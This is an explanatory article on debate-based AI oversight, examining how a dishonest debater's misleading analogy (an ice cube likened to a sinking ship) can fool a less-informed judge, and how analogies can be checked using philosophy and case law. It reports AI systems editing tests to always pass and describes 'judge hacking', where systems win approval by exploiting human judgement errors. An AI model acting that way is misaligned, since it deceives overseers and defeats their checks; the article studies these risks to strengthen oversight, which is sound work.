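# How arguments from analogy mislead judges in debate-based oversight

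## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and where analogies enter

Debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. In training, the verdict becomes the reward, so the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts it among the main approaches to supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check.

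Debaters often have to explain something the judge has never studied. A quick way to do that is to compare it with something familiar, as teachers compare electricity with water in pipes. Such comparisons help people understand, but they can also persuade people of false claims, and a debater defending a wrong answer has a strong incentive to look for a misleading analogy.

### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

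Developers shape much of a chatbot's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards responses that the second model scores highly. RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good response from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot do this, training produces models that sound truthful but may not be.

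*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI system that writes legal contracts. A contract may run to several thousand pages, and even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted, so rating a single contract would cost too much. But if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and decide whether the flaw is real.

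Automatic checks help only where somebody can write a check that captures the whole task. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions software tasks with slightly faulty set-ups, where AI systems often edit the tests to always pass instead of solving the problem.

Irving and colleagues motivate debate by asking what a person can still do as tasks get harder. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a simulated robot's body, but anyone can recognise a good one. On still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to notice without help. An AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticism may be mistaken, so another system has to criticise the criticism, and so on. In a debate, this exchange continues until the judge has enough to decide.

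### The protocol and its central assumption

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

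The judge works from an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The two debaters can be copies of one model, which then improves by playing against itself, as game-playing systems did in Go. Once training is over, the system can simply answer questions and skip the debate. (Some researchers also use the word "debate" for groups of models that discuss a problem and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats that as a separate technique, since it has no judge to persuade.)

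Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who disagree about where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when a debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The complete case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and replies, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters are strong and choose their moves well, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

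A result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this idea precise. Let *H* be a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that its work grows at a manageable rate with the length of the question *q*. If Alice makes one statement *x* and has no opponent, she can win when ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1, meaning that *H* accepts some statement. If Bob may answer with *y*, she needs ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, meaning that there is a statement *H* accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns grows polynomially, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge working alone can solve only problems in the much more modest class P.

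The paper calls this result an analogy and says that trained systems are not expected to reach all of PSPACE. The result also assumes that the judge's final check is sound. That judge, *H*, is an algorithm that the designer picks to suit the problem. Eloquence doesn't affect *H*, but it might affect a human judge.

For people and real AI systems, debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A debater defending a false answer has to keep every new statement consistent with the earlier ones, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can see. If the claim holds, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

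They also describe ways debate could fail. A judge may cling to a false belief whatever the opposing debater says. Or a debater may make one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. If the opponent shows that the weaker point is misleading, the opponent should win under the rules, but the judge may still go with the convincing point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for the general danger that AI systems learn to win approval by exploiting errors in human judgement.

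The 2018 paper tested debate only in a game without language. Two debaters argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that could see nothing else. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. A debater could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed. Few moves in a verbal debate offer the judge that guarantee. Michael and colleagues came closest by letting debaters show the judge verified quotations from a text. Analogies have no comparable safeguard, because a debater can describe the familiar case accurately and still be wrong to apply it.

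In the original protocol, debaters choose their own answers and may both defend the same one, so no one has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead. Irving and colleagues did this in the pixel game, reasoning that if an honest debater beats every liar, a system trained to play well should become honest. The honest debater defends the correct answer, and the dishonest debater defends the wrong one.

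To test whether an opponent makes a difference, researchers compare debate with a condition that has no opponent, which Michael and colleagues call consultancy. A single expert argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides. The expert argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the expert does no better than chance. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also deals with one expert who may be unreliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that experiments have mostly found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate. A misleading analogy is harder to catch in consultancy because the judge must spot the flaw alone, whereas in a debate the judge at least has an opponent who knows the subject and wants the analogy to fail.

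### What an argument from analogy is

An argument from analogy reasons that because two cases are alike in some ways, what holds of one also holds of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives its form in three lines, here slightly shortened:

- *S* resembles *T* in certain known respects.
- *S* has a further feature *Q*.
- Therefore *T* has *Q* too, or something like it.

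*S* is the source, the case the argument draws on, and *T* is the target, the case in dispute. The source is usually more familiar. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example "an electric circuit is like a plumbing system", where the plumbing is the source and the circuit is the target. The mapping matches parts of the source to parts of the target: water to electric charge, pipe to wire, and pump to battery.

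*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) says that two systems are analogous when the relations among their parts match, even if the parts look different, as with water pipes and electrical wires. Once people have matched the two systems, they infer further facts about the target from the source, and these may not be true. Because a narrower pipe passes less water, they may correctly infer that a thinner wire passes less current. But they may also infer that a severed wire spills electricity, as a severed pipe spills water, which is false. Someone who knows only plumbing can't tell which inference is right, and a judge in a debate is often in that position.

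People use comparisons for at least three purposes, and a judge has reason to keep them apart.

A comparison can explain a concept. *Qualitative Analysis of the Interdisciplinary Interaction* records conversations between data analysts and clinical researchers, in which an analyst told a clinician to think of a statistical test as a treatment and the research question as the patient. The features of the question determine the test, just as symptoms determine the treatment. This helps the clinician think about how to choose a test, but it isn't evidence that any particular test is the right one.

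A comparison can also support a conclusion. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect observers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects. The analogy gave him grounds to run trials on animals and then people, and those trials established that meperidine was an effective painkiller. A judge in a debate usually can't run a trial to check the conclusion an analogy suggests.

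The third purpose, fixing how people frame a question, is easier to miss. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as resonating tuning forks, so they searched the light atoms emit for the patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory later explained the spectral lines in an entirely different way. The analogy had shaped what the physicists looked for, and so which observations seemed to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy of this kind can become entrenched, because researchers go on to produce data that fit it. In a debate, an opponent who accepts the frame and disputes only the details may already have conceded the main point.

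A debater may introduce an analogy to help the judge understand a claim, then a few sentences later use it as if it were proof.

### Why debaters reach for comparisons

Some arguments need no comparison even when the judge does not know the concepts. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that one object is the left adjoint of another, that the second object is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can conclude that the first object is unique without knowing what an adjoint is, because the step is purely mechanical. But people constantly reason with concepts that nobody knows how to formalise, and Irving and colleagues expect debates about those to be much harder.

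When a debate depends on a concept the judge doesn't understand, the debater has to explain it in little space. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, and Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters. An analogy to something familiar conveys a whole set of relations in a sentence or two. Gentner notes that importing a large connected system in this way can produce insight far faster than learning piece by piece.

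Debaters can use analogies to win as well as to explain. In experiments that Gentner describes, people produced many more analogies when writing a persuasive argument than when doing a memory task. Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of analogies in debates between AI systems, but AI models can produce them on request. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025), GPT-4 wrote analogies for scientific concepts and picked the best of three candidates, with instructions to look for closely matching relationships. A debater could follow the same procedure and keep whichever candidate seemed most likely to persuade the judge.

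Banning comparisons altogether would hurt the honest debater too. *Analogies in Oncology* (Vogel, 2015) collects comparisons that clinicians use with cancer patients, who often struggle to understand the disease and its treatment. A good comparison helps patients picture what is happening and explain it to their families. An honest debater has much the same task with a judge. A ban could even favour the dishonest debater if the true answer needs an unfamiliar concept and the false one fits what the judge already believes. It would also be hard to enforce, since ordinary technical vocabulary is full of old comparisons, such as electric "current".

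### The ice cube and the ship

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, and found it hard to hold dishonest debaters to a definite position. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in a glass of water, and the solver has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the cube melts.

The water level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside water equal to its own weight, and the melted cube is water of that same weight, so it fills exactly the space the cube took up below the surface. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. An expert can say this in three sentences, but a judge who has never thought about displacement may not see why they answer the question.

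Now suppose the dishonest debater has to argue that the level falls. The cube, this debater says, is like a hollow ship. Air keeps the ship afloat. Let the air out and the ship goes down, and the water in the dock drops. Melting lets the air out of the ice, so the water in the glass must drop as well. (This argument is an invention for the purpose of illustration and does not come from the OpenAI debates.)

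The sinking ship is easy to picture, but that doesn't make it strong evidence. The honest debater has a principle about the weight of displaced water, and may well want to use a ship too, to show how a hull settles deeper as it takes on cargo. The judge has only a few hundred words from each side and can't test the claims in a glass of water. Can a debater with the wrong answer win by offering a more vivid analogy?

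## Setting out an analogy so that it can be checked

The dishonest debater's ship argument leaves out most of its steps. The debater never explains why the water in the dock drops, or what in the glass corresponds to a ship lying on the bottom. Once someone writes these steps down, even a judge who knows no physics can question them one at a time.

Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, adds three critical questions to the basic form of an argument from analogy. Here *A* is the conclusion that the argument carries from the source to the target:

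1. Do the source and the target differ in ways that undermine the similarity?
2. Is *A* the right conclusion to draw in the source?
3. Is there a third case, also similar to the source, that calls for a different conclusion?

The third question can lead to a counter-analogy, a rival comparison that points to the opposite conclusion.

The form relies heavily on similarity, and Walton finds that defining similarity is the main problem in applying the form to real arguments. In a refined version, whether a conclusion follows plausibly from the source also depends on the audience. That suits someone studying persuasion, but a judge facing a skilled debater needs a stricter test. Lumer objects more broadly that many of Walton's schemes are fallacious if their purpose is to lead people to true beliefs.

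Philosophers of science and psychologists have looked more closely at what kind of similarity an analogy needs. Together with Walton's questions, their work suggests a procedure with five steps:

1. Name the source, the target and the conclusion that the debater wants to carry across.
2. Write out the mapping between source and target.
3. State the relation in the source that produces the conclusion.
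4. Ask whether the target has that relation too.
5. List the disanalogies, and ask of each one whether it affects that relation.

The procedure is for comparisons that a debater offers as a reason to believe something. Comparisons that only explain a point don't need it.

### Writing out the mapping

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table with one column for each case, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses. The ship argument looks like this:

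| Ship in a dock (source) | Ice cube in a glass (target) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Steel hull | Ice | Matched parts |
| Air in the hull | Air bubble in the ice | Matched parts |
| Water in the dock | Water in the glass | Matched parts |
| Floats, displacing its own weight of water | Floats, displacing its own weight of water | Known similarity |
| Loses its air when it floods | Loses its air when it melts | Known similarity |
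| Sinks to the bottom | Mixes with the water around it | Known difference |
| The water level falls | The water level falls? | In dispute |

Hesse called the resemblances across a row horizontal relations. The links within a column, such as the one between the hull's sinking and the fall in the water level, are vertical relations. The debater spoke almost entirely about horizontal relations.

Hesse also drew on terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy covers facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. How much is neutral depends on what a person knows. An expert knows that meltwater doesn't sink to the bottom of the glass as a hull does, but a judge may never have thought about it. A dishonest debater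 gains by not mentioning such a difference, because it then stays in the judge's neutral analogy.

A table like this could go on for pages. Ships and ice cubes are both solid, both cold to the touch in winter and both partly under water. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, offered a way to choose among the rows: keep those that match relations and ignore those that match only appearances. An atom resembles the solar system because electrons orbit a nucleus as planets orbit the sun, and it doesn't matter that planets are vastly larger than electrons. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, summarise the distinction and give Gentner's name for the opposite case, "mere appearance", where the parts look alike but the relations differ. A glass paperweight with a bubble inside looks very much like the ice cube, but it sinks. (People searching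 their memory for a comparison nonetheless tend to come up with cases that look alike.)

Gentner also proposed a principle of systematicity, under which a connected system of relations, especially one held together by causes, makes a better analogy than a collection of separate matches. The ship argument does rather well by this standard, because air keeps the hull up, losing the air makes it sink, and its sinking lowers the water. A vivid story often has this kind of structure, so a judge who looks only for structure may be more impressed by the argument after writing it out than before.

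Paul Bartha argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that systematicity is a fallible sign of a good analogy and cannot be what makes it good. One of his examples is the argument that simple organisms might live on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is freezing today and was probably warmer in the ancient past, so the match with Antarctica is more systematic for present-day Mars. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy should support life on ancient Mars more strongly. Surface features can also be good evidence. For example, archaeologists interpreted marks on the necks of ancient Peruvian pots by noticing that potters in Peru today use the same marks to show who owns a pot.

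Gentner's later account includes a test of the inference as well as the match. The inference must be consistent with the mapping and must not contradict what is already known about the target. The second requirement would rule out the ship argument if the judge knew what melting ice does to the water level, but in a debate the judge doesn't know this.

Writing the vertical relations as a sequence of events with blanks makes them easier to check. Walton does this with a lawyer's speech in a lawsuit over Karen Silkwood, a technician contaminated with plutonium at work. The lawyer compared her employer to the owner of an escaped lion, who has to pay for the harm it does however good the cage was. Walton replaces the nouns with letters: *x* is dangerous, *z* owns *x* and keeps it secure, *x* gets out, and *x* harms *y*. Either the lion or the plutonium can take the place of *x*, and every line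 still makes sense. For the ship, the sequence would be that *x* floats with air inside it, the air gets out, *x* sinks, and the water level falls. When *x* is the ice cube, the first two lines are true and the third is false. The judge now knows to question the third line, even without knowing how much the mismatch matters.

### Finding what makes the water fall

Bartha's own test for analogies has two parts. The first, which he calls prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries over. A debater who can't explain why the water falls in the dock hasn't given the judge a reason to expect any particular result in the glass.

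Numbers make the connection clear. Suppose the cube contains 90 g of ice, and replace the ship with a toy hull made of 90 g of steel, small enough to float in the same glass. One cubic centimetre of water weighs about 1 g, so both objects displace 90 cubic cm of water while they float. (Even 30 cubic cm of air in the bubble would add only about 0.04 g.)

The melted ice takes up 90 cubic cm as well, so the level stays where it was.

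When the hull floods and sinks, it displaces only the volume of its own steel. Steel weighs about 7.85 g per cubic centimetre, so the 90 g hull now displaces about 11.5 cubic cm of water, down from 90 when it floated. In a glass with a cross-section of 50 square cm, the level falls by nearly 1.6 cm.

One equation covers both cases. Let *m* be the object's mass, *A* the cross-section of the glass, *ρ* the density of the material once the air has gone, and *ρ*<sub>w</sub> the density of water. If *ρ* is at least as great as *ρ*<sub>w</sub>, the change in level is

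Δ*h* = (*m*/*A*) × (1/*ρ* − 1/*ρ*<sub>w</sub>).

For steel, 1/*ρ* is smaller than 1/*ρ*<sub>w</sub>, so the change is negative and the water falls. For meltwater, the two densities are equal and the change is zero. Air doesn't appear in the equation.

A judge who can't follow the equation can still learn this by considering a third case, as in Walton's third question. If a wooden hull of the same weight is flooded instead, it loses its air just as the steel hull did. But wood is lighter than water, so the boat still floats, low in the water, and the water level doesn't change.

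| 90 g object | Displaces while floating | Displaces or adds afterwards | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel hull, flooded | 90 cubic cm | 11.5 cubic cm | Falls |
| Wooden hull, flooded | 90 cubic cm | 90 cubic cm | None |
| Ice cube, melted | 90 cubic cm | 90 cubic cm | None |

Both boats lose their air, but only the steel one lowers the water level. The debater's explanation was therefore wrong even for ships. The air matters only because it keeps afloat a material that would otherwise sink.

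Hesse's stricter version of this test required the vertical relations in the source to be causal. That works for the ship example, but Bartha thinks it excludes too much, because mathematicians use analogies that involve no causal relations. He also cites Benjamin Franklin, who listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so Franklin reasoned that it might attract lightning as well. He knew of a strong correlation between the twelve properties and this attraction, but no causal connection, and he called for an experiment.

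### Asking whether the target works the same way

The second part of Bartha's test is potential for generalisation. There must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and "no critical disanalogy between the domains". A disanalogy is critical if the target lacks something that the connection in the source depends on.

Bartha illustrates the test with a case from geometry. Among rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, among boxes with a fixed surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. Counting the differences between boxes and rectangles won't show whether this guess is sound. Bartha recommends starting from a proof of the result about rectangles and asking what it uses. One proof uses the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The analogy holds because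 the same is true of three positive numbers. A box with sides *a*, *b* and *c* has faces with areas *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. The sum of these areas is fixed and their product is the square of the volume, so the volume is greatest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube.

The ship argument fails this test because the water level in the dock falls only because steel is denser than water, and meltwater is not. Many other differences don't affect the argument, such as the ship having a crew, the dock holding seawater, and steel rusting. An honest debater can answer the argument by explaining the difference in density. Listing all the other differences would waste words and might look desperate.

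Hesse correspondingly requires that the target not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. Physicists once used the flow of fluids to understand the conduction of heat. Fluid is conserved as it flows, so the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard when they discovered that heat is not conserved. Bartha objects that nobody can say what is essential without knowing what the analogy is for. The ship example supports his objection. It misleads about what happens after melting, but it is very useful for working out how much water a floating object displaces, so the honest debater might want to use it too. A judge shouldn't reject a source for the whole debate just because one argument from it has failed.

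Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge an analogy, though John Stuart Mill came close to recommending it in the nineteenth century. He thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the chance that they agree in a further one is about nine in ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why this fails. The total depends on how someone divides up the properties, and the sample is never random, because an advocate will emphasise similarities and a critic differences. Debaters are trained to do this. Some similarities also give no support to the conclusion. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

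The honest debater can also offer a better source. A very light cup holding 90 g of water floats in the glass and displaces 90 cubic cm. When the water is tipped out of the cup into the glass, it takes up the same 90 cubic cm that the cup displaced, so the level stays the same. This counter-analogy is almost as easy to picture as a ship, and it passes both parts of Bartha's test because the cup's contents and the meltwater are the same substance and return to the glass in the same way.

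Even a good analogy usually supports only a modest conclusion. Bartha defends his test as a way of showing that an idea is plausible enough to deserve investigation, and he doesn't claim that passing it makes the idea probable to any particular degree. Some analogies support much stronger conclusions. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flowing through pipes, because the same equations govern both. At the other extreme, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because they too orbit the sun and turn on their axes. A judge choosing between two answers should ask how strong a conclusion the analogy supports. If it only makes an answer worth investigating, the judge still needs other evidence before choosing that answer.

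### Real sources and invented ones

The ship argument depends on facts about real ships. Other analogies use invented cases and are checked differently. Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, calls the first kind inductive and the second a priori.

An inductive analogy uses a real case to support a prediction. For example, some people argue that citizens can abolish war because citizens' movements helped to abolish slavery. This argument works only if slavery was in fact abolished, the movements did much to end it, and war resembles slavery in the ways that made reform possible. Someone could challenge each of these claims with historical evidence.

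An a priori analogy supports a decision about how to describe or treat something. Govier's main example comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Most people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that a woman likewise has no duty to sustain a fetus when doing so would be a great burden on her, even if the fetus is a person. The analogy depends on whether the invented case has features that justify the decision and whether the real case shares them, so it doesn't matter that nobody has ever been in the violinist's situation. Freeman (2013), in *Govier's Distinguishing A Priori from Inductive Arguments by Analogy*, says that the link between those features and the decision rests on something other than observation, such as moral intuition,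 and that further considerations can still overturn it.

The five steps apply to both kinds of analogy, but the third step calls for different support in each. The judge needs evidence about what produces the outcome in the source if the analogy is inductive, and a reason for the decision about the source if it is a priori. An invented case can mislead the judge when a debater uses it to make a prediction. Suppose the question is whether capping rents reduces the supply of housing, and a debater describes an imaginary town whose buildings fell into ruin after a cap. The debater decided what happened in the town, so the story can show how such a decline might happen but is no evidence that a real cap would cause one.

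### Does every good analogy rest on a general principle?

The equation for the water level gives the answer for ice directly, so once it is available, the comparison with the ship is unnecessary. Some philosophers think that all good a priori analogies are like this. On their view, the conclusion really rests on a general principle, and the argument is deductive, meaning that its premises, once complete, guarantee its conclusion. Govier shows why this view is tempting. If *A* has a feature because of properties *x*, *y* and *z*, then it seems that everything with *x*, *y* and *z* must have the feature. If that claim is added as a premise, the conclusion about *B* follows without any mention of *A*.

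Waller (2001), in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, defends the deductive reading. In his version, both sides accept a judgement about the source, and a principle is the most plausible reason for accepting it. The principle also covers the target, so to be consistent, both sides must judge the target the same way.

His best argument concerns what to do when people disagree about a difference. Suppose someone objects to Thomson that a woman is biologically related to the fetus, while the kidnapped person and the violinist are strangers. If one person says this difference matters, another says it doesn't, and neither can give a reason, they can only repeat their intuitions more forcefully. To get further, they have to ask why the kidnapped person may disconnect, and then see whether the answer depends on the two being strangers.

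According to Waller, people don't always have the principle ready and may have to revise it as they consider new cases. Thomson's example suggests at first that nobody has to save a life unless they have taken on the obligation. But the philosopher John Martin Fischer imagined someone on a solitary holiday in a remote cabin who finds a starving stranger at the door. Most people would feel obliged to take the stranger in, though they had done nothing to take on that obligation. Waller therefore narrows the principle to fit both cases: nobody has to let another person use their *body* to stay alive unless they have taken on the obligation.

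Govier accepts that an analogy commits the arguer to some general claim, but denies that the claim is one of the premises. Often nobody knows exactly what the claim is, and a critic who supplies the wrong one attacks an argument that nobody made. One of her examples is John Locke's argument that an unjust conqueror gains no rights over the conquered, just as a robber gains no title to a house by forcing its owner to sign a deed at knifepoint. A critic might assume that this rests on the principle that promises made under force give no rights. Someone could find an exception to that principle, but Locke's argument might not have depended on such a sweeping rule. Govier thinks it is usually better to stay with the two cases and look for a difference that matters. *Should a priori analogies be regarded as deductive arguments?* (Govier, 2002), a reply to Waller, adds that if the audience has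 to think hard to produce the principle, it can't have been part of the original argument.

Guarini (2004), in *A Defence of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments*, reports something similar from his teaching. Some of his students begin by rejecting both abortion after rape and every principle that would permit it. After hearing the violinist analogy, some of them change their minds about abortion but still won't endorse any principle. It seems unlikely that the analogy worked by reminding them of a principle they already held. Guarini also points out that an analogy can be stronger or weaker depending on how closely the cases match, whereas premises either guarantee a conclusion or they don't.

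Juthe (2005), in *Argument by Analogy*, likewise treats these arguments as a distinct type, neither deductive nor inductive in the ordinary sense. The dispute has continued since. Botting (2017), previously a defender of the deductive reading, gave it up because it couldn't explain why a second and a third source add to the force of the first. If one source and a principle already guarantee the conclusion, more sources should add nothing. Botting (2021), in *Deductive analogy defended*, then returned to the deductive side. Others look for a position in between. Shecaira (2013) describes one proposal on which the arguments are deductive but still open to defeat by new considerations. Liao (2024) argues that an analogy combines an appeal to principle with a weighing of similarities, so that the comparison can't be eliminated. (Lawyers have a version of the same dispute over precedents.)

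The most useful compromise for a judge may be one that the computer scientists Todd Davies and Stuart Russell proposed in the 1980s. They suggested that an analogy can rest on a rule about which factors determine the outcome, without stating what the outcome will be. Suppose a used car's value depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If two cars match on all six, they have the same value, but somebody still has to know the price of one of them. In the ice cube case, the judge would ask the debaters which factors determine the change in water level. One is the density of what remains after the air has gone, and the hull and the ice differ in that respect. Bartha cautions that people often use analogies because they don't know all the factors, as when researchers test a drug on animals before people.

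So a judge can reasonably ask for a principle, or at least a list of factors, when the debaters disagree about whether a difference matters. But Govier's warning applies to honest debaters too, who may know the right answer and state the principle badly. Suppose the honest debater says that melting floating ice never changes the water level. The opponent can reply, correctly, that the level falls if the ice has a steel ball frozen inside it. The honest debater loses a point because the principle was too broad. The answer is still right, though, because the cube in question has only air trapped inside it, and melting it doesn't change the water level.

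## How courts compare cases, and which of their checks carry over

Common-law courts have long dealt with rival analogies. Opposing lawyers each point to a different earlier case, and the court judge decides which of the two cases the new one resembles, usually explaining the choice in writing. Much of this looks like a debate between AI systems, so people who design such debates might hope to borrow from the courts' methods.

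### A steamboat, an inn and a sleeping car

On the night of 17 June 1889, a passenger named Adams travelled from New York towards Albany on the steamer *Drew*. He locked the door of his stateroom, fastened the windows and left $160 in his clothes. A thief apparently reached in through a window and took the money. Adams sued the steamboat company. The jury found that he had not been careless, but nobody had proved that the company had been careless. The only question on appeal was whether the company had to pay anyway.

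The precedents supported both sides. Innkeepers had to repay guests for stolen belongings even when the innkeeper had done nothing wrong. But New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, had ruled that a railroad had to repay a passenger robbed in his sleeping-car berth only if the railroad had been negligent.

In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co* (1896), O'Brien wrote for a unanimous Court of Appeals in favour of the passenger. He first explained that the innkeeper rule exists because guests have to place unusual trust in an innkeeper, who has the opportunity and the temptation to rob them. He reasoned that a passenger takes a stateroom for the same reasons that a guest takes a room, and runs the same risk. The steamer was therefore "for all practical purposes, a floating inn".

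O'Brien then distinguished the sleeping-car case, meaning he accepted the decision but argued that the new case differed in a way that mattered. A passenger in a berth can't expect the same protection from thieves as one in a stateroom, because a berth is open to the carriage and a stateroom locks. The berth was also an optional extra on top of a railway ticket, whereas the steamboat company took full charge of the traveller.

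O'Brien also gave an argument that would support Adams even if the comparison with an inn failed. The company was already liable for passengers' baggage, including a reasonable sum of money packed in a trunk. O'Brien saw no good reason to protect the same money less when the passenger kept it in his clothes. This source is much closer to the target than the inn is, because the company, the passenger and the voyage are the same and only where the money is kept differs.

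Other courts considered the same comparisons and disagreed. In *Dunn v. New Haven Steam Boat Co*, the court found no parallel between an innkeeper and a steamboat company that had given a passenger a berth. In 1899 the New York Appellate Term held in *Williams v. Webb* that a sleeping car is unlike an inn, but acknowledged that a Nebraska court had decided the opposite. Courts reached opposite conclusions even though experienced lawyers had argued these cases in full.

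### Five accounts of the floating inn

Legal theorists disagree about what the comparison with an inn contributed to the decision.

Edward Levi, who wrote a classic study of legal reasoning, admitted that arguing from case to case is logically flawed. Weinreb's *Legal Reason* reports that he valued it anyway because it lets the law change along with a community's views and so helps to keep the peace. Cass Sunstein's related idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" describes people who agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. One member of O'Brien's court might have thought that strict liability discourages theft by the crew, and another that passengers had paid for security. Both could sign an opinion that likened a steamer to an inn. Such agreement is useful to a court because it has to end disputes between people who may never agree on principles. Agreement is worth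 much less in a debate about facts, because judges with different theories of buoyancy could all accept the comparison between the ice cube and the ship and wrongly conclude that the water level falls.

Brewer (1996) argues in *Exemplary Reasoning* that a legal analogy needs a rule to warrant it and a rationale to justify the rule. Finding the rule takes some imagination, but anyone can then test it. In the steamboat case, the rule might be that whoever rents a private room to travellers and takes charge of them for the night must repay them for what thieves take. This rule covers the inn and the steamboat but not the sleeping car, as O'Brien wanted.

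The rationale is harder to apply. O'Brien justified the innkeeper rule by the guest's trust and by the danger of theft. But an open berth is easier to rob than a locked stateroom, so if the danger of theft justifies strict liability, sleeping-car companies should face it too. His distinction between steamboats and sleeping cars works only if trust matters more than the danger of theft, and if a locked door encourages the passenger to rely on the company. A reader who stops at the phrase "floating inn" could easily miss this.

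Brewer also describes how a court distinguishes a precedent. His example is *Mills v. Wyman*, in which a father promised to repay a stranger who had cared for his gravely ill son, then broke the promise. Earlier cases had said broadly that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise enforceable. The judge, Parker, noticed that all of those cases involved an earlier, legally binding promise that some other law had later cancelled, as when a bankrupt's debts are discharged. The father had made no such earlier promise, so Parker narrowed the rule and the precedents no longer covered him.

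In Brewer's scheme, this step only blocks an inference. The earlier cases stop being a reason to make the father pay, but they don't become a reason to let him off. O'Brien's point about the locked door likewise meant that the company could no longer rely on a precedent, but he still needed the comparison with the inn or the baggage to show that it was liable. A judge in a debate can easily forget this after watching one debater refute the other's comparison. The failed comparison supports neither answer, so the judge has to look at what else each side has offered.

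Weinreb denies that an analogy needs a rule of Brewer's kind. He compares legal argument to a Tinkertoy construction set, in which each piece joins directly to the next, because factual similarities link one case to another without a hierarchy of principles above them. In his chapter *Steamboats, Broadcast Transmissions, and Electronic Eavesdropping* (2005), he uses the Adams case and notes that the court went from the issue to the innkeeper rule "without further elaboration". He says that people solve everyday problems in the same way, and that lawyers often attack each other's analogies but hardly ever object to analogy itself.

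A court still has to know which similarities matter. Frederick Schauer and Barbara Spellman argue in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* that people perceive similarity through their knowledge, experience and training. That could well explain O'Brien's confidence. Someone who has read hundreds of liability cases may see at once that the lock on the door matters and the river doesn't. But the judge in a debate usually lacks that expertise and so can't rely on a feeling that two cases are alike.

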